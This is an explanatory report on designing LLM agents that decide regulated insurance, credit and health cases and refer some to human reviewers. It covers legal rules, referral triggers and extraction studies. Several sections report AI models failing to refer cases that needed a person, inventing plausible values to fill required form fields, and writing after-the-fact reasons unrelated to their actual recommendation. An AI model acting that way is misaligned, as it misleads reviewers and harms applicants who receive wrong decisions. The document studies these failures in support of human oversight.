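# When LLM agents should refer regulated decisions to human reviewers

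## How an agent's case reaches a human reviewer

Insurers, lenders, health payers and public agencies make many decisions under written policies, such as whether to insure a bakery, grant a loan, pay for an operation or award a benefit. Some of them now give part of this work to agents that run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that read and write text. The agent reads the case file, extracts the facts, applies the policy, and then either decides the case or refers it to a person. Research papers also call this referral escalation, deferral or abstention. A decision that takes effect without a person looking at the case is an automated decision, and insurers call the practice straight-through processing. The referral rate is the share of all cases that the agent refers.

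Institutions refer cases to human reviewers to keep an agent's mistakes from reaching customers. This works when the agent refers the right cases, reviewers have time to read them, and reviewers change the recommendations that are wrong. Suppose an agent would get 100 cases wrong in a month and refers 60 of them. If reviewers correct half of those 60, 70 cases remain wrong. If the agent referred all 100 and reviewers still corrected only half, 50 would remain wrong. Psychologists call the tendency to accept an automated system's mistakes automation bias.

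The calculations from here on use made-up figures for a hypothetical insurer that receives 10,000 small-business applications a month. Each referral takes a reviewer 20 minutes and costs $20, and a wrong automated decision costs $400 on average. Referring every application would cost $200,000 a month and take about 3,333 hours, roughly the working time of 21 people. If the insurer referred none, every mistake would go uncorrected, and each would cost as much on average as 20 referrals.

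### From submission to record

In *Governing the Edge*, Singh and Bhowmick (2026) follow one application through their prototype for commercial insurance. The applicant is a fictional courier firm in Chicago with three cargo vans. It wants $500,000 of liability cover and $75,000 of cover for damage to the vans. Its main driver has a drink-driving offence from 2021, a reckless-driving offence from 2022 and an at-fault accident from 2023.

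The documents arrive as a PDF or an email. One LLM agent cleans up the text, and another fills in the fields of ACORD 125, the standard US application form for commercial insurance. An extraction schema is a fixed list of fields like this, with the values each may take. For the courier firm, the agent enters three vans, an average age of four years, a working radius of 120 miles and three major driving violations. The strictest policy rules later apply only to these entries, so they cannot correct a fact that the agent misread or had no field for.

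Three more agents then score the fleet, the driver and the business. They query outside sources such as driving records, credit profiles and federal safety ratings, although the prototype uses stand-ins that return synthetic data. The safety lookup fails for the courier firm because the application has no federal registration number. The agent records the gap and lowers its confidence.

Next the system applies the policy's ten underwriting rules. Six are hard stops, which ordinary program code enforces by comparing a field with a limit. The other four are warnings, which an LLM judges and which only lower the confidence score. Two or more major violations in three years is a hard stop. The courier firm's violations field contains a 3, so the check fails and the application goes to a person without being priced. If it had passed every check with a confidence score of at least 0.80 out of 1,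 the system would have priced it and issued a final decision on its own.

The case goes to an underwriter, the employee who decides which risks the insurer takes on. The underwriter also gets the broken rule, the risk scores, the agents' explanations, a log of the steps and a recommendation to decline. The run took a little over three minutes, compared with 35 to 45 minutes by hand. The underwriter's share of the work varies between designs. McKinsey's *The future underwriting operating system*, a consultancy's proposal not backed by operating results, has underwriters approve, amend or decline a prepared recommendation in medium-complexity cases and lead complex ones from start to finish.

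The record remains after the reviewer's decision closes the case. The prototype logs each lookup with its time, inputs, outputs, duration and success or failure. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) proposes also keeping the retrieved policy passages, the model's output, any human override and the reason for any referral. A reason code is a short standard label for that reason, such as the number of the driving-violation rule.

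Designers differ most over whether code or an LLM applies the policy. Singh and Bhowmick put the strictest rules in code, while Richardson and colleagues have the LLM apply a 143-page underwriting guidebook. Code cannot misapply a limit, but it needs the right number in the right field. An LLM can also use information written in free text, though it may overlook some of it. When Singh and Bhowmick ran the courier file through a single LLM prompt with no separate rule check, the LLM quoted a premium of $5,200 and did not flag the drink-driving offence, which was recorded in the free text of the driver's history.

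Across their 20 synthetic scenarios, however, the prototype reached the correct outcome less often than the single prompt, in 70% of cases against 75%. It got all six hard-stop cases right, but only two of the six warning cases and two of the four that called for referral because of low confidence. Twenty cases are too few to rank the designs, and the prototype relied on a small model running on local hardware for its warnings. Still, it failed in cases that no hard limit on a single field could settle, which are the ones where a designer most needs referral to work.

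### Three grounds for referral

A case can go to a person because a rule requires it, however confident the agent is, as with the courier firm. The rule may depend on the size or nature of the risk. In the prototype, for example, it covers fleets of more than 20 vehicles and property worth over $10 million at one location. It may also depend on the outcome, as when an insurer has a person read every refusal before it is sent. The law imposes some of these rules, and the institution chooses the rest.

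A case can also go to a person because the file or the policy does not settle it. Richardson and colleagues wrote 635 synthetic applications for business owner policies, the standard package of cover for small firms, across 127 types of business. One describes a neighbourhood grocery and café in a mixed-use building. The guidebook accepts a grocery only if it occupies less than 5,000 square feet, and neither the application nor any outside source gives the area. This is an out-of-schema case: a material fact is missing, contradicts another, or has no field or permitted value in the schema. In a policy gap, the facts are known but the written policy yields no outcome, so gathering more facts would not help. An example would be a grocer that rents out its kitchen at night to a delivery-only restaurant, if the guidebook had rules for groceries and for restaurants but none for a shared kitchen.

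The last ground for referral is that the agent is likely to be wrong, even though the file and the policy together contain the answer. Another of the synthetic applications states that a market leases 12,000 square feet and uses the front half for groceries. That half is 6,000 square feet, which is over the limit, so the agent should reject the application. The best system that Richardson and colleagues tested, a pipeline of three cooperating agents, got 78.0% of such multi-step cases right. It got only 81.9% right even where the application openly stated a breach of a single rule.

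In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*, Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 300 commercial underwriting tasks that they designed with professional underwriters. Depending on the model, the final answer was correct in 30% to 90% of tasks. In tasks that called for product recommendations, two of the smaller models named products absent from the insurer's guidelines 58% to 66% of the time. Success also fell by as much as 20% when a model had to get the same task right on repeated attempts. These models date from 2025, and current ones are stronger. The inconsistency matters more here than the averages, because when an agent answers the same readable file differently on different runs, its designer has reason to ask how sure it is. Designers usually set a referral threshold, and the agent refers a case when its estimated probability of being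 right falls below that threshold. This works only as well as the agent is calibrated, meaning how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

Distinguishing these grounds is useful because they call for different remedies. A more capable model will make fewer mistakes on readable files, but it cannot supply a floor area that nobody wrote down, and a rule that reserves a case for a person applies however good the model is. The results of Richardson and colleagues are consistent with this. Replacing a small model with a much stronger one raised the three-agent pipeline's overall accuracy from 85.1% to 86.5%. Switching the stronger model from a single prompt to that pipeline, which explicitly checks for missing facts, raised accuracy from 77.6% to 86.5%.

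### Missed and unnecessary referrals

An agent that chooses between deciding and referring can go wrong in two opposite ways.

| | The agent decides | The agent refers |
|---|---|---|
| **The case should go to a person** | Missed referral | Correct referral |
| **The agent would decide correctly, and no rule reserves the case for a person** | Correct automated decision | Unnecessary referral |

A missed referral does not always produce a wrong decision. An agent that guesses a grocery's floor area may guess accurately, and an agent that ignores a hard stop may reach the same decision an underwriter would have. An auditor therefore needs to measure both missed referrals and residual error, the share of automated decisions that are wrong.

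Unnecessary referrals also come to light much sooner than missed ones. An unnecessary referral reaches a reviewer's queue within minutes, takes 20 minutes of paid time and appears in that month's workload figures. If the agent wrongly accepts an applicant it should have referred, the insurer collects the premium as usual and discovers the error when a claim comes in or an auditor pulls the file. If the agent wrongly declines the applicant, they probably buy cover elsewhere, and the insurer learns of the error only if they complain. At the invented insurer, 300 unnecessary referrals cost $6,000, the same as 15 wrong automated decisions. Every team leader can see the 100 hours spent on the referrals, but the month's reports may not show the wrong decisions at all.

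Researchers who write their own test cases know the right answers in advance, so unlike an insurer, they can count the cases an agent decided when it should have referred them. Richardson and colleagues used 635 applications, including 127 in which the decisive fact is unavailable anywhere and the only correct response is to refer. Their accuracy figures imply that the single prompt referred 72 of these and decided the other 55 without the evidence. The three-agent pipeline referred 107 and missed 20. A manager who watched only the review queue would have seen 35 more cases arrive under the better system, and might have asked for a lower threshold.

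Of all the applications in the set, 163 (25.7%) should go to a human reviewer. That share reflects how the researchers composed the set and does not predict the share at a real insurer. The researchers do not offer a correct referral rate. They say the threshold for referral depends on the relative costs of a false acceptance, a false rejection, an unnecessary review and a delay to the customer, so a cautious insurer may reasonably refer more applications than a high-volume online one.

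### Where such agents are in use

At the start of 2026, agents that decide cases on their own were still rare among European insurers. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found nearly two-thirds using generative AI. Most were at the proof-of-concept stage, and most applications served internal tasks such as extracting data from invoices and medical reports. Mitton and Smith (2026) interpret the same results in *Generative AI EU Market Survey* as showing limited willingness to let agents act on their own, particularly in customer-facing work.

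Some large insurers use AI for the early steps and leave the decision to an underwriter. AIG uses a generative AI tool at Lexington, its subsidiary for hard-to-place risks, and aims to reach 500,000 submissions there by 2030, according to Insurance Journal's *AIG's Zaffino* (2026). Reinsurance News reports that AIG is also building a system in which one agent may extract the data and another evaluate the risk against the underwriting guidelines, to supplement the underwriters' own analysis. *AI speeds up underwriting, but the decision stays human* (Davis, 2026) quotes an executive at the specialty insurer Hiscox as saying, "We're not automating the decision-making." When an underwriter decides every case, the agent doesn't have to choose which ones to refer, but the quality of each decision depends on how carefully the underwriter checks what the AI has prepared.

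Allianz fully automated 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025 and sends a claim to a human expert when the system is uncertain, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. In Australia, it uses seven specialised agents on small claims for food that spoiled in a power cut. Its accounts of the human role there differ. According to *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, a claims professional makes every payment decision. Allianz's later article on responsible AI mentions only that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. The difference matters in practice because, if handlers see only the rejections, a wrong payment can go out without anyone reading the claim.

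The highest automation figure from a named insurer is in The Hartford's *2026 Letter to Shareholders* (2026), which reports that the company quotes over 75% of new business policies from admitted markets (state-licensed insurers) without human intervention. The company credits a quoting tool, but insurers automated quotes with fixed rules long before LLMs existed, so the figure may not reflect LLM use. As Coverager's *Hartford adds buy button to small business flow* points out, it is also unclear whether a quote here commits the insurer to providing the cover.

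US Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, began a trial called WISeR on 1 January 2026. The trial covers six states in its first year and is due to end on 31 December 2031, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. It may end sooner, because a finding by the congressional watchdog has put it at risk of repeal, as Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* describes. Doctors in the six states must seek advance approval for certain procedures. Contractors use AI to review the requests and issue initial decisions, but a licensed clinician must sign off before any formal denial, as PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports. The sign-off rule applies to denials, however confident the software may be, but not to approvals.

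## Choosing the cases that must always go to a person

The first design step is to list the cases that a legal or internal rule reserves for a person. Legal rules come first because a designer cannot trade them off against cost. Some laws require a person to make the decision, some let the agent decide as long as the customer can ask for a person afterwards, and one requires only that somebody be able to step in.

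In the European Union, the main provisions are Article 14 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*). The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22. The US has no general equivalent, but state health-insurance laws such as California's SB 1120, the rules of Medicare's WISeR trial and the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act each cover some regulated decisions.

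| Rule | Decisions it covers | Where a person comes in | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on an individual | Before the decision, unless an exception applies; under most exceptions, on request | In force; amendments under negotiation |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | The same | On request afterwards; before the decision in some cases that use health or other sensitive data | Fully in force since 5 February 2026 |
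| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems, including those for personal credit, life and health insurance, and public benefits | Somebody must be able to intervene | Applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| California SB 1120 | Health insurers' decisions on medical necessity | Before any denial, delay or change | In force since 1 January 2025 |
| Medicare's WISeR trial | Advance approval of certain procedures in six states | Before any denial | Running since 1 January 2026 |
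| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit | Nowhere; the lender must give reasons | In force |

### Data protection law in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the institution must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. A lender with a borrower's explicit consent can therefore let an agent refuse the loan, provided that a person reviews the refusal on request. The GDPR protects individuals, so at the invented insurer it matters mainly for applicants who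 trade under their own name.

Under this wording, a company could avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), limited this in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The German court hearing the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU ruled that the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation and the lender would be unable to give one. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two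 data processing practices* (CJEU, 2023), the court's press summary, adds that the German court still had to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

A reviewer who accepts an agent's recommendation almost every time acts much like the banks in that case. The ruling does not settle whether Article 22 applies to such reviews, because it concerned two separate companies and the gap in protection between them. A high rate of agreement may also simply mean that the recommendations are good. Still, an institution that relies on human review to stay outside Article 22 would be unwise to assume that a reviewer's signature is enough.

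The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. An early text from the member states appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure, according to the digital-rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Three-way talks with the other EU institutions were still ahead, White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The 2016 wording applies until those talks produce a law.

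The UK has moved further from a prohibition. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, an institution may generally automate a significant decision if it informs the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health data. A life insurer that uses medical records, for instance, must involve a person in the decision unless it has either the applicant's explicit consent or a contractual or legal ground combined with a substantial public interest.

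The Act also addresses passive reviewers in its definition of a solely automated decision, which is one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". The UK's data protection regulator explains how it reads this phrase in draft guidance of 31 March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should consider the relevant data, have the authority to change the outcome, and have the training to understand the system and its limits. A person must review every case before the institution applies the decision. Spot checks and designing the system do not count. The institution should record how the person was involved. On this reading, a decision that a reviewer merely approves is still solely automated, and the customer is entitled to all the safeguards.

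The guidance was issued for consultation and is not binding law, though the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says it will inform a statutory code of practice. The regulator has already found that many employers described their recruitment tools as decision support when there was often no meaningful human involvement, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

### The AI Act's duty to make oversight possible

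Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the institution using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

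Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to read each loan or benefit file. An agent that decides most loan applications alone could satisfy Article 14 and still need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR, so a lender has to check both. Article 14 addresses whether reviewers have the means to disagree, and doesn't forbid them to approve everything. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) interprets it as requiring engineers to build oversight into the system, so a written procedure alone is not enough.

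They give 2 August 2026 as the date when the high-risk duties begin, but a separate amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and postponed those duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include assessing an individual's creditworthiness, deciding eligibility for public benefits, and assessing risk or setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Property and liability cover for a business is not on the list, so the invented insurer's agent would fall outside it.

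### US rules on denying care and credit

California's SB 1120 is stricter about who decides than either European text. It bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another clinician competent in the relevant field must determine medical necessity, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. A clinician who signs a list of denials without opening the files would not be doing what the statute describes. The ban covers only unfavourable outcomes, but the statute's next sentence reserves every determination of medical necessity for a clinician, so it is less clear whether a plan may automate an approval that depends on medical necessity.

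Other states have passed similar laws with different wording. Since September 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly", which makes it hard to justify using an agent to draft the denial. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment. A national health payer would find it simplest to write one referral rule that meets the strictest wording and use it in every state.

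The clinician's sign-off that Medicare's WISeR trial requires for denials does not reveal how closely the clinician read the file.

Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must notify the applicant, generally within 30 days of a completed application. The lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Saying that the applicant fell short of an internal standard or a qualifying score is not enough. These rules do not require a person to take part, but they still affect which cases a lender should refer, because the reasons must describe the factors that the lender actually considered. An LLM can write a plausible reason after the fact that had little to do with its recommendation, so a lender could sensibly refer any refusal that its agent cannot tie to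 a recorded fact and a numbered policy rule.

### Automating approvals and referring declines

Several of these rules protect people from unfavourable decisions, so institutions often let the agent approve cases on its own but have it refer every case it would decline. WISeR works this way, as does the version of Allianz's claims process in which handlers see only potential rejections.

Sending only the proposed declines to reviewers reduces their workload. Suppose the invented insurer's agent would approve 8,500 of the month's 10,000 applications and decline 1,500. Reviewing the declines takes 500 hours and costs $30,000, which is 15% of the time and cost of reviewing every application. If 10% of the proposed declines are wrong and reviewers correct half of those, they prevent 75 mistakes. At the average of $400 per mistake, that saves $30,000, which equals the cost of the review.

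No reviewer checks the approvals. If 3% of the 8,500 are wrong, that makes 255 mistakes a month, which cost $102,000 at an average of $400 each. The average does not show who bears the loss. A wrongful decline largely harms the applicant, who loses the cover, while a wrongful approval first harms the insurer. Approvals can also harm customers, for example when a borrower receives a loan they cannot repay or a benefits office later reclaims an overpayment.

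The asymmetry also creates an incentive to approve. If someone adjusts the agent so that 200 proposed declines become approvals, the queue shrinks by 67 hours and the month's figures improve, whether or not those applicants qualified. An institution that uses this design therefore needs another control on approvals, such as a cap on the amount an agent may approve or regular audits of a sample.

"Decline" also needs a careful definition, because an insurer can offer half the requested limit, add an exclusion or charge a much higher premium without refusing cover. SB 1120 covers changes and delays as well as denials. Other fields could sensibly follow this model and require human review for any outcome materially worse than what the applicant asked for. Approvals can also fall under data protection law. The UK Act's rules for law enforcement cover only decisions with an *adverse* effect, but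 its general rules do not use that word, so a significant approval issued without human involvement still requires the safeguards.

The institution can also add its own triggers, for instance for large sums or unusual trades. Some cases will meet both these and the legal triggers, so adding the counts would overstate the total. If the insurer also refers 400 high-value applications, and 100 of them are already being referred as proposed declines, the total is 1,800, or 18% of all cases. The referral rate cannot fall below 18%, whatever the confidence threshold.

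### Triggers in code and triggers in the prompt

A designer can write a trigger into the agent's prompt or into program code. A model may overlook or reinterpret an instruction in its prompt, but it cannot override a check that runs outside the model.

The code can check a trigger based on amount before the model sees the case, which saves the cost of the model's analysis and avoids showing the reviewer a recommendation that might sway them. It has to check a trigger based on outcome afterwards, because it cannot refer a proposed decline until the model has proposed one.

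*Governed Agentic Process Automation* (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, 2026) tested a coded trigger on 166 synthetic records of new employees who needed access to a contact-centre company's systems. The company's policy required human approval for the 43 employees with both high data access and a managerial or contractor role. The agent chose among three levels of caution: standard, enhanced and human approval. The code worked out the minimum level the policy allowed, using the strictest rule if several applied. It then applied either that minimum or the agent's choice, whichever was more cautious.

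Without the coded minimum, the model Qwen2.5 sent none of the 43 to a person. It chose "enhanced" for all of them, a raised level of caution but one short of referral. Its overall accuracy was still 74%, because most employees needed no approval. Llama3.1 referred all 43, along with 10 employees who did not need it. With the minimum in place, neither model missed a case, but llama3.1 still made eight unnecessary referrals because the minimum can only raise the level of caution.

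The perfect score with the minimum was guaranteed because the code and the answer key came from the same policy. The researchers had kept the rule out of the prompt, so the 43 misses show what happens when a designer leaves referral to a small model's judgement, not how often a model disobeys a rule it has been given.

The comparison with a written policy comes from *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026), a study from the bank Santander's AI lab. It gave Llama 3.1 70B a policy in its prompt and 300 synthetic banking cases, divided equally among credit approvals, fraud alerts, sanctions screening, money-laundering reviews and checks on concentrated risk. Each case had an amount, up to five regulatory flags, and scores from 0 to 1 for risk and for how complete the file was. The model could approve, approve with conditions, decline, escalate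 or defer. Escalating and deferring are both referrals, and deferring is for cases that lack information.

In the second version, eight coded gates could take the decision away from the model. The program checked the first seven in order before calling the model, then applied the eighth to the model's answer.

| Condition | Forced outcome |
|---|---|
| Risk above 0.9 and a sanctions flag | Decline |
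| Risk above 0.85 and at least three flags | Escalate |
| Amount over $1 million and risk above 0.7 | Escalate |
| Completeness below 0.15 | Defer |
| Money-laundering flag and risk above 0.7 | Decline |
| Insider flag | Escalate |
| At least two severe flags and risk above 0.6 | Decline |
| Completeness below 0.3 | Defer, or escalate if risk is above 0.7 |

Three of these gates decline a case without human review. That may suit a sanctions check, but an institution that must have a person review every decline would need to make these gates refer the case instead. The ICO's draft guidance distinguishes a system that evaluates someone from one that applies a simple rule a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A gate that depends on a personal risk score looks more like an evaluation.

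The gates settled 32.7% of the cases. Accuracy rose from 42.2% with the prompt alone to 90.9%, and the share of deferrals that contained nothing useful to the reviewer fell from 27.3% to 7.4%. These uninformative deferrals typically cited "the complexity of the situation" without naming a missing document or a rule.

Both improvements need qualifying. The researchers gave every deferral from a gate a perfect score for usefulness, because its template states the figure and the limit it crossed. About 41% of the deferrals that the model still wrote itself were empty, no better than before. The overall fall in the share of empty deferrals was also not statistically significant in the ordinary test cases, because the prompt-only version made so few deferrals. The gates gave reviewers more usable reasons by replacing the model's text with a template.

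The accuracy gain is harder to attribute to the gates. The researchers set the correct answers with rules based on risk, flags and completeness, the same facts that the gates use, which favours the gated version. Accuracy rose by 48.7 percentage points, but the gates could have added at most 32.7, even if the model had previously got every gated case wrong. At least 16 points must have come from cases the model still decided. The second version included three other changes: a minimum standard for written reasons, a set of candidate decisions generated before the model chose one, and a safeguard on the random numbers used to generate them. The researchers removed these one at a time but never removed the gates alone, so the experiment does not show how much the gates contributed.

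When the researchers reordered the fields and softened the wording about risk without changing any number, the prompt-only version changed its decision in 33.3% of cases and the gated version in 26.0%. Such rewording cannot affect a gate, so the gated version's changes came from cases that reached the model. When the researchers removed flags and lowered completeness to imitate missing documents, the gated version's accuracy fell to 38.8%, compared with 33.1% for the prompt-only version. Part of that fall comes from the scoring. The correct answers were set before the information was removed, so a justified deferral could count as an error.

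Overall, the evidence favours putting a trigger in code when it depends on a number or category that the agent extracts reliably, and in the prompt when it needs interpretation, as when an application hints at an undeclared business. Rombach and colleagues divide the work in a similar way, with code determining which steps are compulsory and the model doing the reading within each step. They also note that software can confirm only that the model chose a permitted severity level, not that it chose the right one.

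A coded trigger also needs a rule for blank fields. If the grocery's floor area is missing, a program may treat "area of 5,000 square feet or more" as false and let the application through. The check should pass only when the field contains a valid value below the limit, and a blank should send the case to a person.

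## Detecting facts that do not fit the extraction schema

Sending blank fields to a person works only if the agent leaves a field blank when the information is missing. An LLM that has to complete a form often enters a plausible value instead, and the code that applies the policy cannot distinguish this value from one the applicant supplied. The agent may also force an unusual fact into the nearest permitted value, or leave it out because no field covers it. All three mistakes produce a record that looks complete, so the coded triggers do not refer the case to a reviewer.

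### How forms lead models to guess

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested how the format of an answer affects guessing. One task gave 13 models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, and asked how people were reacting, which nobody could know from that information. GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in one of 40 trials when it could answer in ordinary sentences, and in all 40 when it had to fill in a form with required fields. All nine open-weight models also made one up in every trial with the form.

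The type of field also affected whether the model guessed. In another task, a customer had phoned a support line and nobody had transcribed the call. GPT-5.5 chose the customer's mood from a closed list in all 20 trials, but it never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in a free-text field. Insurers use many closed lists, for construction types, alarm systems and yes-or-no questions about sprinklers. Policy rules can use these values directly, so a guess in one of these fields is especially harmful.

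Instructions in the prompt gave little protection when the form had required fields. Telling the models not to infer people's reactions cut made-up answers from 39% to 4% when they wrote in sentences, but with required fields it made no difference for four of the six models Usman tried, with ten trials each. A model's behaviour on one form also did not predict its behaviour on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made up the public's reaction in 90% of trials but never made up the customer's complaint. The tasks were synthetic and covered only these two subjects, so an insurer would need to test its own model on its own form.

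Some designers explicitly ask the model to guess. When a model cannot find a required value, the prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, tells it to use the schema's default or, for a closed list without a default, the first value in the list. If an insurer copied this rule and its list of construction types had no default and began with "masonry", the model would record every building of unknown construction as masonry.

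A minimum length for a list has a similar effect. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) gave eight open-weight models 558 real documents and asked them to list every item of a certain kind, such as the requests in an email. Even with no minimum, 34.5% of the lists were too long. When the schema required more items than the document contained, the share rose to 55.4%. When asked for at least three requests from an email that made only one, a model listed the request, a sentence that asked for nothing, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". An insurance form that requires at least one past claim could likewise lead a model to record a remark about a fire next door as a claim by the applicant.

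### Five kinds of out-of-schema case

The examples below imagine a bakery that applies to the invented insurer.

| Kind of case | Example | What the record may show |
|---|---|---|
| Absent fact | The application does not mention whether the kitchen has sprinklers | "Sprinklers: yes" |
| Contradictory sources | The application lists 8 employees and a payroll return lists 14 | "Employees: 8" |
| Value outside the list | The bakery occupies a converted shipping container, but the list offers only wood frame, masonry and steel frame | "Construction: steel frame" |
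| Material fact with no field | A scooter rental firm charges its batteries in the bakery's storeroom overnight | Nothing |
| Unreadable output | The agent's reply breaks off halfway through the list of past claims | A partial record, or none |

A blank field can also mean that the agent overlooked a fact that is in the file. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of structured extraction, counts these omissions separately from hallucinations, in which the agent supplies a value that the document does not contain. Rereading the file may correct an omission, but a fact that is not in the file has to come from another source.

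### Letting the agent leave a question open

The simplest remedy is to add "not stated" to every closed list and let the agent leave other fields empty. When Usman gave every field such an option, GPT-5.5 stopped making up the public's reactions. The nine open-weight models still made them up in 60% to 100% of trials. Usman also ran five of these models with software that restricts output to what the schema permits, so the option was always available. In about 200 trials, none of them chose it for any of the three fields about the public's reaction.

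An insurer that runs a small model on its own hardware therefore cannot assume that the model will answer "not stated" when a fact is missing. The insurer can test this by deleting facts from old applications and counting how often the agent gives that answer.

For lists, the best remedy is to set no minimum number of items. When Barali and Paudel used software to enforce a minimum, 90.1% of lists contained too many items, and letting the model enter "N/A" reduced this only to 51.0%. Where the schema merely stated the minimum, telling the models in the prompt that fewer items were fine removed the effect on average. But the models then missed 24.3% of the true items, which for an insurer could be past claims, compared with 17.0% when there was no minimum.

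An "other" value lets the agent record the shipping container, ideally with a note that describes it. The agent may still pick the nearest listed value, or it may choose "other" too often. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a study of Bengali social media posts, GPT and Grok chose "Other" far too often for posts that people had classified under subjects such as technology and education. Suppose the invented insurer's agent chose "other" for 500 of 10,000 buildings, and only 100 of them fell outside the list. The 400 unnecessary referrals would cost $8,000 a month.

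Referring every case with a blank field would be far more expensive. If a schema has 40 fields and each is blank in 2% of applications, independently of the others, about 55% of applications will have at least one blank. Reviewing them would cost the insurer roughly $110,000 a month. The agent should refer a case only if the missing value could change the outcome. Where code applies the rules, it can check this by trying each permitted value. If the bakery qualifies on the same terms with or without sprinklers, the agent doesn't need to refer the application because that field is blank.

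### Checking the record against the file

A designer can require the agent to copy out the passage that supports each value, and have code confirm that the passage occurs in the file. This catches text that the model invented, but not real text that it misused, such as the sign-off in the email. In Barali and Paudel's test, 46.6% of the surplus items passed this kind of check when the schema stated a minimum. A stricter check uses another model to judge whether the passage supports the value, although that model can also be wrong.

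Calculated values need different treatment because no passage contains them. For the market that sells groceries in half of its premises, the agent should cite the total area and the phrase "front half", and let code calculate the grocery area.

Code can also compare fields. For example, the grocery area cannot exceed the total floor area, and a firm founded in 2024 cannot have had a claim in 2019. These checks catch contradictions and some misread numbers, but they miss errors that are consistent with each other. They also miss any contradiction that the agent resolved while filling in the form. If the source gives both 8 and 14 as the number of employees but the schema has room for only one, the agent has to choose, and the code never receives the other number.

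The schema therefore needs to hold more than one value for a fact, each with its source. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026) describes a system that extracts information from companies' written procedures. When two passages conflict, the system keeps both values with their citations, marks the conflict, lowers its confidence and leaves the choice to a human reviewer. In the paper's example, one section of a document gives a probation period of 90 days, and another gives 60 days for part-time employees. A person may need to decide whether this is a contradiction or a general rule with an exception.

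### Searching for what the record leaves out

All of these checks start from the fields in the schema, so they miss facts that have no field. The system has to start from the file to find them.

Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, has one model read each invoice twice, using different prompts. In one reading, the model is asked for the value of a particular field, and it tends to give an answer whether or not the invoice contains that value. In the other, it scans the whole page and reports the most prominent values it finds. A value that appears only in the first reading is more likely to be a guess.

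Kumar, who works for the software company Perfios, scored each extracted value by combining this comparison with other signals, such as the text's legibility. Given a correct and a wrong value from the 267 in the test set, the score ranked the correct one higher about 93% of the time, compared with about 71% for the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words. Without the whole-page reading, the score still reached 91%, so most of the improvement came from the other signals. The whole-page reading also covers only values that belong in the schema's fields, so it would miss the scooter batteries.

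To find the batteries, the agent must ask which facts in the file could affect the decision but appear in no field. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* describes an optional step that does something similar. Its standard schema has 17 types of information, which by the paper's estimate cover about 95% of the content of company procedures. In the optional step, the model creates a new type for anything that does not fit, then extracts the document again with the longer list. An insurer's policy has no rule for a newly created field, so the insurer's agent should list the facts that do not fit and refer the case if any could affect the decision.

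Such a list can fill up with facts that are already in the record. *HUGO-CS* (Price, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to extract experiments from research papers on cold spraying, a method of coating and repairing metal parts. The schema included free-text fields for relevant details that fitted nowhere else. The LLM often filled these with summaries of facts it had already recorded, while human labellers more often left them empty. If the insurer referred every application with a non-empty list, these repeats would overwhelm the reviewers. The system should first remove any item already in the record.

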